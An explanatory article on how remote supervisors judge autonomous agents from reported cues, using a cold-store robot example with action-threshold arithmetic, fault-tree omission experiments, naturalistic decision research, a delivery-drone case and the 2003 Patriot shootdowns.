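# Human oversight of autonomous agents when the supervisor cannot see the situation directly

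## What a supervisor knows when all information is reported

In human oversight of an autonomous agent, a person called the supervisor may approve, redirect or stop a machine or program that otherwise does a task by itself. The agent can be a robot, a vehicle, a weapon or software that uses a computer on someone's behalf. The supervisor does not carry out the task and often cannot see where it happens. For example, a radar operator watches symbols on a screen, a ground controller waits for a spacecraft's signal, and a programmer reads an agent's summary of the code it has changed. From such information, the supervisor has to judge the agent's condition, whether its plan is sound, and which course of action to choose.

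Suppose a robot works at night in an unstaffed cold store. Its job is to load the last pallets, shut the door and wait for permission to move on to another building. At eleven o'clock, a supervisor thirty miles away sees the message "door closed" on a screen. If the door is shut, the supervisor should send the robot on, but if it is open, the stock will spoil by morning. The supervisor has only a reported cue, meaning any sign of the situation that arrives through a sensor, a display, another person or the agent itself.

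### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied this position since the 1960s under the name supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared it to managing staff in their workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

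In the strict sense of supervisory control, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them. A broader sense also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a tidy display, with no immediate feedback. For example, a cold-store robot that closes the loop pushes the door, senses whether the latch has caught and pushes again if it has not, while a robot without feedback runs its motor for four seconds and stops. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which of these is happening, because in both cases the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer.

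They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Reported cues come in at the monitoring step, and a false one causes errors in the later steps. A supervisor who reads a false report that the door is shut does not intervene. If nobody ever connects the spoiled stock with the robot, the supervisor also learns, wrongly, that the robot can shut doors.

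Showing the supervisor more data would not necessarily fix this. Sheridan and Hennessy assume that no supervisor can follow every event in a complex system, or digest every relevant fact even with access to it, so their ideal system shows only what a particular decision requires. But the layers of automation that hide detail from the supervisor during normal operation make it very hard to work out what state the system is in when something breaks.

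### Situation awareness

The usual term for what a person knows about a situation at a given moment is situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley first formally defined in 1988. It has three levels. Perception (level 1) is taking in the relevant elements and their current condition. Comprehension (level 2) is understanding what those elements together mean for one's goals. Projection (level 3) is anticipating what will happen next. In the cold store, the supervisor perceives that the door is shut, comprehends that the stock is safe and the robot can leave, and projects that the temperature will hold until morning.

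Reported cues can be absent, wrong or late, and in each case the problem starts at level 1 and carries into the higher levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 cases from an incident reporting system, reproduces Endsley's catalog of errors, which lists absent cues first, as data that were not available. Wrong cues fit the catalog less well, because its entry for misperception covers information that a display presents correctly and a person takes in incorrectly. A supervisor who accurately reads a false message about a door perceives the screen correctly but is wrong about the door, and she cannot tell that from where she sits. A late cue describes an earlier moment and leaves her ignorant of the present. It does most harm at level 3, because her forecast starts from a situation that no longer exists.

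The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979 had all three defects at once. A relief valve opened as designed when pressure rose but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the plant's electronics had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought this meant the valve was shut and did not heed other indications, so the leak went on for more than two hours. The printer that logged alarms ran more than two hours behind events, and several instruments went off their scales and gave no usable reading. The operators also misunderstood the situation. An emergency system had started automatically and was pumping in water, but they feared overfilling the plant and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. If they had left that pump alone, the core would have escaped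 damage even with the valve stuck open.

Critics of situation awareness call the concept circular because an investigator infers from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness, then uses that loss to explain the decision. This is a fair objection to naming "loss of situation awareness" as the cause of an accident. It is a weaker objection to using the levels of situation awareness to locate a particular fault, because an investigator can establish what the valve light was wired to without first knowing what the operators decided.

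### What a report can reflect

The words "door closed" can stand for four different things, and the screen may look identical in each case.

| What the message reflects | What has happened | Why the door may still be open |
|---|---|---|
| The command sent | The software issued the order to close | The motor jammed or lost power |
| A sensor reading | A switch at the latch made contact | Ice is pressing on the switch |
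| The agent's belief | The software weighed its readings and expectations and settled on "closed" | It misread an image, or shut a different door |
| The actual state | The door fills its frame | It cannot be |

A remote supervisor cannot observe the actual state directly and has to infer it from one of the other three. The inference is only as reliable as the supervisor's knowledge of which one the screen shows. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light showed that a valve had been commanded to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

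Modern agents mostly report beliefs. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a system in which several drones search a river for a drowning person. Each drone runs its camera images through a vision model and raises an alert when the model's confidence passes a set level. A commander then looks at the pictures and confirms or refutes the sighting. The alert conveys the drone's belief, while the pictures are a sensor reading, which is more direct evidence of what is in the river. The paper also calls for drones to explain their decisions on request, giving the information they had at the time and a rationale. An explanation helps a supervisor see why the drone believes what it does, but it gives no more direct evidence of what is in the water. A drone that has mistaken a log for a swimmer will still give a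 coherent rationale for tracking it.

With software agents, the substitution can become a habit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers checking the work of coding agents treat the agent's plan as a stand-in for what it did, and test results as a stand-in for correct code. The study defends these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. That seems right but incomplete, because a plan states only what the agent intends to do, much like the signal sent to the valve.

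### Four questions about any case

Whether the supervisor is watching a radar track or a coding agent, the same four questions bear on the decision.

A supervisor who relies on reports may not know whether a relevant action or explanation is missing from the options. People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out, so a screen that offers "send robot on" and "hold robot" may keep the supervisor from thinking of a third possibility, such as asking the robot to pull on the handle. A request that comes too late can leave the supervisor with no options. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the supervisor has been notified but has no control.

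The information a supervisor lacks depends on the level at which they review the agent's work. The same paper observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level argument, such as a wrong file name in a command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the broader point that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or arrives after the change that matters. The arithmetic below supports the paper's call for an independent basis for judgment.

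State confirmation establishes the current condition of the agent and its surroundings. Plan confirmation establishes what the agent will do next and whether that serves the goal in those conditions. Either can succeed without the other. For example, the robot may be right about the door and then set off for the wrong building. Confirming both at every step is a lot of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver must keep in mind, including the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and multi-step plan, and concludes that current interfaces do not support this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the next actions are.

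*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides justified confidence into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the cold store, the claim is that the door is shut and the evidence is the message. The argument would be something like "this message appears only when the latch switch makes contact, and the switch rarely sticks." Richard and colleagues regard the argument as the weak part for AI agents, and they caution that having an operator present does not by itself establish human oversight.

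A supervisor's confidence is a poor substitute for that argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They caught the defect substantially more often on some tasks than on others, but were about equally confident across tasks.

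### The action threshold

How probable must it be that a report is true before acting on it beats not acting? Call that probability *p*. Suppose that acting gains an amount *B* if the report is true and loses an amount *L* if it is false, both measured against not acting. The expected value of acting is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is greater than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Medicine has long used the same rule to decide when a disease is probable enough to treat. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*B* + *H*), which is the formula above with *H* standing for the loss.

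In the cold store, suppose sending the robot on is worth 1 if the door is shut and −9 if it is open. The threshold is then 0.9.

*B* and *L* are measured relative to not acting, so the threshold also depends on the fallback, which is what the agent does if the supervisor doesn't answer. So far, the robot has lost nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that waiting loses 2 whether or not the door is shut, for example because another building needs the robot. Then acting on a true report gains 3 and acting on a false one loses 7, so the threshold drops to 0.7. The more harm the fallback does, the less evidence a supervisor needs before telling the agent to act.

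*L* must also be the full loss if the door is open. A supervisor who sets *L* at 2 because an open door would be bad but hardly ever happens counts the probability twice, once in *p* and once in *L*. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related double count in medicine, where the same events sometimes define both the disease and the harm.

Suppose the supervisor knows from experience that the robot gets the door properly shut on 80% of nights. The robot reports "door closed" 95% of the time when the door is shut and 40% of the time when it is open. Over 1,000 nights, the door is shut on 800, and the robot reports "door closed" on 760 of those. The door is open on the other 200, and the robot reports "door closed" on 80 of those. The supervisor therefore receives the report on 840 nights, so *p*, the probability that the door is shut given the report, is 760/840, or about 0.905.

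That is just above the threshold of 0.9. If the robot gave its false report on 43% of open-door nights rather than 40%, the figure would be 0.898 and the supervisor should hold the robot. Starting from 79% of nights instead of 80% would also bring the figure below 0.9. Few supervisors know their agents' error rates to within three points, so a result this close to the threshold is a weak reason for confidence.

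### A second report

Asking the robot again gives the supervisor no new evidence if the robot consults the same iced-up latch switch and sends the same message. The second message is false on the same 80 nights as the first and true on the same 760, so the probability stays at 0.905.

An independent check is evidence whose errors have a different cause from those in the first report. Suppose the store has a camera on the opposite wall that is as fallible as the robot. It indicates "closed" on 95% of the nights when the door is shut and 40% of the nights when it is open, regardless of what the latch switch is doing. Its reading matches 722 of the 760 true messages and 32 of the 80 false ones. When both indicate "closed", the probability that the door is shut rises to 722/754, or about 0.96.

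Most real checks fall between the repeated message and the camera. If the second source copies the first on half the nights and is independent on the other half, agreement brings the probability to about 0.93. The drone commander on the river is in roughly this situation. Looking at the pictures avoids the vision model's mistakes, but glare and overhanging branches can still obscure the drone camera's view. In the design Agrawal and colleagues describe, the commander can ask for more images from other heights and angles, which removes part of the shared error.

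Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, can also make a human check less independent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A person who reads "door closed" and then glances at a dim camera image is relying partly on the message to interpret the image. Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984 how relatively inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves. They noted that an operator's behavior depends on how trustworthy the system seems. An operator who trusts the system too little spends time rechecking low-level functions that work.

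The threshold assumes that the supervisor makes the decision. Whether an agent should defer to a person who knows less than it does is a separate problem, which game theorists have modeled.

### What a check is worth

At 0.905, the formula favors sending the robot on. But the formula compares only acting with not acting and omits the option of finding out more, so this result does not mean the supervisor should stop looking. Djulbegovic and colleagues state that the classic threshold applies when no further diagnostic information is available.

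Over the 840 nights with a "door closed" message, a supervisor who always sends the robot on gains 760 and loses 80 × 9 = 720, for a net gain of 40, or about 0.05 per night. With a perfect check, the supervisor would send the robot on only when the door was shut, gaining the same 760 and losing nothing, or about 0.905 per night. The perfect check is therefore worth up to about 0.86 per night, some eighteen times the net gain from acting at once. It is worth this much because the expected loss from acting at once, though just small enough to justify acting, is nearly as large as the expected gain.

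The fallible camera provides more than half of that. If the supervisor sends the robot on only when the camera agrees, the gain is 722 and the loss is 32 × 9 = 288. The net gain is about 0.52 per night, an improvement of 0.47, even though the robot waits needlessly on 38 nights when the door is shut. A repeated message from the latch switch adds no value.

Checks also take time, money or attention, and at some point they stop being worthwhile. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore uses two thresholds instead of one. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between. If checking the cold store camera carries no penalty, it is worthwhile when the probability is between about 0.79 and 0.99. Outside that range, neither a reassuring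 nor a worrying picture would move the probability across 0.9. If each look carries a penalty of 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 0.97. The supervisor's probability after the "door closed" message is 0.905, which falls within both ranges, so the supervisor should look at the camera before letting the robot go.

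## How people overlook missing options: the fault-tree experiments

The cold store calculation covered only two possibilities, that the door was shut or that it was open. Most faults have many more possible causes, and a supervisor often works from someone else's list of them. In the 1970s, three psychologists at Decision Research, a research firm in Eugene, Oregon, measured how well people notice what such a list leaves out.

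### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers draw fault trees to estimate the risks of systems too new to have an accident record, such as a burial site for nuclear waste. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a more familiar problem, a car that fails to start. Their full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labeled "all other problems." They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide the 100 among the branches.

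Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches plus "all other problems" (the "battery tree"), and 26 saw only starting, ignition and mischief plus "all other problems" (the "ignition tree"). The instructions warned all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The researchers later gave the full tree to 13 professional mechanics and the battery tree to 16 more. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average answers reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

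| Delays per 100 blamed on | Students, full tree | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | about 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
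| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* | | *44.1* |

Delays assigned to a branch should move to "all other problems" when that branch is removed from the diagram, because removing it does not change how often cars fail to start. On the full tree, students assigned 39 of every 100 delays to starting, ignition and mischief together. When those branches were removed, "all other problems" grew by only 6.2, or about 16% of the 39. On the ignition tree, it grew by 14.9 of the 53.3 delays that should have moved, or 28%. The remaining delays went to the causes still shown, which is why battery trouble rose from 26 to 43 in 100.

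Two of the student groups had fewer than 30 members, but the gaps are large and appeared again in a second study. In that study, people who saw a short tree also judged starting failures less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. A short list of ways an agent might fail could therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is, as well as misdirect the search for a particular fault.

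Experience appears to have helped the mechanics, so Slovic and colleagues seem too harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. On the same battery tree, mechanics moved about 41% of the missing delays to "all other problems," compared with 16% for students. The mechanics' figures are imprecise because they come from groups of 13 and 16. The mechanics still put "all other problems" at less than half of what it should have been.

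### Why the missing causes stay missing

The psychologists explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who does not see "ignition" on the page may never think of it. In other research that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States had similar biases. They published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, though diseases killed about 16 times as many people. It is hard to tell from this whether the newspapers shaped readers' estimates or reflected their interests.

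Two other explanations do not involve forgetting. The categories may be ambiguous. A driver who turns the key and hears a click might blame the starter if the tree has a branch for it, and the battery if it doesn't. Or people may trust whoever wrote the list. The instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies," so a student could reasonably conclude that anything unlisted was minor.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes an experiment designed to separate these three explanations. Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility, which should change the answers only if trust matters. They also observed separately which causes people could generate, to isolate availability.

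The 1978 figures also bear on all three explanations. Trust should matter least to mechanics, who know that a chart of major starting problems ought to include ignition, so their remaining shortfall suggests another cause. Ambiguity may account for part of it, because a car whose engine turns over without firing may have either a fuel or an ignition problem. Mechanics attributed about 10 delays in 100 to the fuel system on the full tree and about 23 when ignition was missing. The availability explanation predicts that people who know more causes will make a smaller error. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports this prediction, reporting that people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased, though even they did not adjust completely for the omissions.

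A fourth possible explanation is that people start by dividing the total evenly among the categories they see, then adjust. Psychologists call the resulting pattern partition dependence. It fits another finding by Fischhoff and colleagues in the original study, that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment, found support for partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than expected.

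If this is right, even the small rise in "all other problems" is weak evidence that students thought about what was missing. An even split gives each branch 14.3 delays on a seven-branch tree and 25 on a four-branch tree, so someone who split the total evenly would add 10.7 delays to "all other problems" without thinking of any omitted cause. The students with the battery tree added 6.2. The mechanics and the students with the ignition tree each added about 15, so an even split cannot fully explain their answers.

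The explanations suggest different remedies. If causes fail to come to mind, a supervisor should write down the ones she can think of before looking at the screen. If the categories are ambiguous, the designer should define them. If people trust the list too much, the designer should tell them how it was compiled and what it omits. The experiments give little reason to think that an "other" button is enough, because every tree had an "other" category and people still overlooked missing causes. The problem also arises when an agent supplies the list of plans.

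### Recognizing one workable option

People who work under pressure often consider hardly any options, even though these experiments make long lists look essential. The American psychologist Gary Klein described how they manage this in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), which he co-edited. The book also includes an argument that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions. *Taking Stock of Naturalistic Decision Making* reviews the field that grew out of this work and credits it with drawing attention to how experts assess situations and generate options, which earlier research had neglected.

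Klein called his account recognition-primed decision. A fire commander who arrives at a burning house recognizes a familiar type of fire, and so knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goal is realistic and how to respond to a fire of that type. The commander then imagines carrying out that typical response in this particular house, without comparing it with other options. If it works, the commander gives the order. If it runs into trouble, the commander modifies it or moves on to the next typical response.

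Klein's main evidence came from interviews with experienced fire commanders about past incidents. Of the 156 decisions they described, fewer than 12% showed any sign of comparing options. But in an interview after the event, a commander may forget an option he considered for only two seconds. Chess is a more direct test, because strong players can rate the moves independently. Klein and others asked players to think aloud about unfamiliar positions and found that the first move a player mentioned was usually good, and far better than a random legal move.

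Recognition gives less protection against a wrong diagnosis. Imagining the response tests whether an action would work in the situation the commander has recognized, and the action can pass that test even if the actual situation is different. In the cold store, a supervisor who reads "door closed" and imagines the robot driving to the next building will find no flaw in the plan. An unexpected event may reveal the mistake later, but only if the supervisor hears about it.

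### What officers do with their doubts

Recognition sometimes fails or leaves doubts. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, studied such cases using accounts by 102 students at the Israeli army's staff college, most of them officers ranked between captain and lieutenant colonel. Before a course on decision-making, each student described a decision under uncertainty that they had experienced. The researchers defined uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and sorted the accounts by the type of doubt and the officer's first response to it. Two judges who independently sorted a sample of 40 cases agreed closely.

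They found five strategies for coping with uncertainty. Officers could reduce it by gathering facts, asking for advice or following standard procedures. They could fill a gap with an assumption and drop it if new evidence contradicted it. They could weigh the pros and cons of competing options. They could head off trouble by preparing for it. Or they could suppress the doubt by ignoring it, following a hunch or taking a gamble.

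| Type of doubt | Reduce | Assume | Weigh | Forestall | Suppress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the situation | 20 | 13 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 54 |
| Missing information | 7 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| Options too evenly matched | 3 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 32 |

Officers chose a strategy according to the type of doubt. They mostly tried to reduce uncertainty when they could not make sense of a situation, made assumptions when they lacked information, and weighed pros and cons when options were too evenly matched. None described putting numbers on the uncertainty, which the action threshold requires. About two-thirds of the doubts were about the officer's situation or role and the rest were mainly about outcomes, which fits Klein's view that most of the effort goes into working out what is happening.

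Forestalling was rarely a defense against the unforeseen. In 26 of the 28 cases, the officers prepared for specific bad outcomes they had already thought of. Only one built up a general readiness to respond to surprises, and only one kept the action reversible. Lipshitz and Strauss counted five cases in which officers invented a new option, and in all five they did so because the existing options looked bad, with either only drawbacks or an even mix of advantages and drawbacks. A supervisor whose screen shows one attractive option does not have that reason to look for another.

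The study relies on what officers remember doing and cannot show whether it worked. Its sample is small and unrepresentative. Suppression is probably more common than 14 cases in 122, because people may be reluctant to admit to a gamble. The researchers also used their results and earlier theories to propose a hypothetical sequence. In this sequence, people first try to understand the situation. If they fail, they look for more information, and if there is none to find, they make assumptions. If several options seem good enough, they weigh them, and they suppress their doubts only as a last resort.

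### Criticizing the first reading

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and colleagues developed the recognition/metacognition model, which connects quick recognition with slower thought. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In the model, a person begins with a first reading of the situation, as in Klein's account, and then looks for three kinds of weakness in it: gaps in the evidence, evidence that conflicts with the reading, and unreliable assumptions. The person then tries to repair the weakness, for example by collecting more data, remembering a similar case or replacing the assumption.

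This takes time, so the model includes a quick test of whether to think further. The person does so if there is time to delay, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or something about it does not fit. Otherwise, the person acts on the first reading. The test is a rough substitute for the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer used to decide when a medical test is worth doing.

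An earlier study of fighter pilots by Cohen and others, quoted by Lipshitz and Strauss, shows how people choose assumptions. When their sensors showed a threat they could not classify, the pilots assumed the worst, reasoning that a threat they could not identify was probably new and more dangerous. When they could not confirm that there was a threat, they tended to assume there was none, because evasive action would expose them to threats they knew about, though they might speed up the plan as a precaution. In both cases the pilots based their assumption partly on the absence of information, so a broken sensor could mislead them.

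Cohen, Freeman and a colleague tested training based on the model with US naval officers in simulated tactical scenarios. Trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with their first assessment and thought of more alternatives. This is the most direct evidence that people can learn to extend an incomplete set of explanations, but thinking of more alternatives does not guarantee thinking of the right one. The officers also had plenty of cues to interpret, so we shouldn't expect the same gain from a supervisor who has only one line of text.

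The quick test can also fail, because judging whether a situation is familiar relies on the same recognition that may be mistaken. If a false message looks exactly like a true one, the situation will seem familiar, and a supervisor who follows the test will act.

### When a few options are enough

Experts can manage with few options when the situation is like ones they have met before, the cues reliably indicate which ones it resembles, and they have learned how earlier cases turned out. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been skeptical of expert intuition, agreed on roughly these conditions in 2009.

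Experience alone does not prevent overconfidence. In another study that Slovic and colleagues report, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none did. Designers can also miss a whole branch of the fault tree. Several early DC-10 airliners failed in flight because the designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

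Mechanics deal with familiar faults and usually find out whether a repair worked, yet they did much worse on the questionnaire than their experience would suggest. In a garage, a mechanic turns the key and listens, and the sound brings a cause to mind whether or not it is on a chart. The questionnaire removed such cues and left only the chart. This difference partly reconciles the fault-tree experiments with Klein's studies of fire commanders.

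A remote supervisor is usually more like the mechanic with the questionnaire than the mechanic in the garage. The supervisor has few cues, may be unable to tell false ones from true ones, and may never learn what was wrong. A supervisor who handles the same well-understood fault every day can still rely on recognition, but for a rare fault the supervisor needs some other reason to be confident that the first explanation is correct.

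### A silent delivery drone

Suppose a drone is delivering a parcel to a farmhouse twelve miles away. At 2:10 it reports that it is on course. It should have confirmed the delivery at 2:20, but by 2:26 the supervisor has heard nothing, and the drone does not answer a status request. The supervisor's screen lists the possible causes as "radio mast down," "out of range behind the ridge," "landed with low battery" and "other."

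In the company's experience, of every 100 silences this long, 33 happen because the mast is down, 32 because the drone is behind the ridge, 10 because it has landed with a low battery, 10 because it has hit a wire, 8 because the customer has carried it indoors, and 7 for some other reason. The drone is still flying in the first two situations, which account for 65 cases. In the other 35, a driver has to fetch it.

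Waiting another 15 minutes instead of sending a driver now gains 3 if the drone is flying and loses 7 if it is not, so the supervisor should wait only if the probability that it is flying exceeds 0.7. With the full list, the probability is 0.65, and the supervisor should send the driver. But the screen omits wires and customers, which account for 18 cases. A supervisor who moves only 16% of those to "other," as the students did with the battery tree, gives "other" about 10 cases instead of 25. If the supervisor spreads the remaining 15 or so proportionally among the listed causes, the probability that the drone is flying appears to be 0.78, and the supervisor waits.

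An experienced supervisor might not do this calculation. She knows that drones often lose contact near this ridge, and she expected this one to reconnect by 2:24. It is now 2:26, so the delay no longer matches what she expected. A drone on the ground could be damaged or lying in a road, and she has a minute or two to spare. By the quick test, she should think further.

In her first reading, she assumes that the drone is still in the air, though she has had no position for it since 2:10. She then notices that another drone using the same mast is reporting normally, which rules out a mast failure. Removing the 33 mast-failure cases leaves 67, and the drone is flying in 32 of them, or about 48%. Even the supervisor with the short list would now put the figure at about 64%, which is below the threshold, so the check corrects the decision although the list is still missing options.

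She tells the driver to set off, since she can call him back, and holds the next drone due on that route. Both steps make sense whatever has happened to the missing drone. Then she phones the farmhouse and asks what the customer can see, without suggesting an answer. The customer says it was raining, so she brought the drone in with the parcel still attached, and it is on her kitchen table.

That confirms the drone's state but not what it will do next. After half an hour without contact, its fallback is to take off and fly home, so the supervisor asks the customer to switch the drone off before 2:40.

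## Confirming a target from a screen: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike the drone supervisor, who could phone the farmhouse and had a minute or two to think, an air-defense crew may have one minute in total and nobody at the scene to ask. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, each time after the screen showed an enemy missile that did not exist. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and all three people aboard died.

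### How a radar track becomes a missile on a screen

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system to explain how these parts work together. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by its flight profile and other characteristics. The crew sees this classification, which may be wrong, as a symbol on a display. They are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft should be, and then decide whether the rules allow them to fire.

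The Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it will shoot if the crew does nothing. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time to work through each engagement manually, and the Army came to rely on it afterward.

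The crew's other main cue comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground unit sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an encrypted form called Mode 4 and an unencrypted code called Mode 1. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much harder to interpret, because it could mean an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

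### The loss of the Tornado

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the first shootdown, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes its findings. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft in a pair. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any interrogation during the mission.

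The transponder most likely failed because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The switches showed the navigator only what he had set the transponder to do, much as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. There was a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

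The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The aircraft's flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, and the symbol on the screen showed one heading straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement let them fire on such a missile in self-defense. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

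The crew had less evidence than it might seem. The table sets out the cues that bore on the decision, using the board's findings.

| Cue | What the crew had | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the screen | An anti-radiation missile approaching | The criteria covered many missiles sold worldwide and also fitted a descending Tornado |
| Mode 4 reply | None | The transponder might have failed |
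| Mode 1 reply | None possible, because the battery had not loaded the codes | Whether the aircraft would have answered |
| Wider picture of the airspace | Only what came by radio through a neighboring battery | Whether a friendly aircraft was due there |
| Later flight path | Not yet available | Whether the track would keep behaving like a missile |

The missing Mode 4 reply could not serve as an independent check on the symbol, because the computer had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. A crew that treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate evidence would have counted the missing reply twice. The board concluded that the absence of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but having them might not have helped much. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 interrogation either.

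A view of the wider airspace would have been more independent, since its errors would not have come from the Tornado's transponder. The battery had no such view because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A nearby battery, which relayed its messages, had voice and data links to battalion headquarters. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

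That explanation did not appear on the screen. The board's summary does not record what the crew discussed, and the only course of action it describes is firing in self-defense. The crew had at least two other options. They could have used the relay to ask about friendly aircraft, if a minute was long enough to get an answer, or held fire for part of that minute. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In principle, a crew can also switch off the radar that an anti-radiation missile is homing on, but this radar was protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles.

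### The Navy F/A-18

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look before firing. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track as soon as it was ready. Two Patriots brought down White's aircraft (The Register, 2004).

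The interceptor was a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, which was not there, and found the F/A-18. He doubts the launch crew knew what they had hit.

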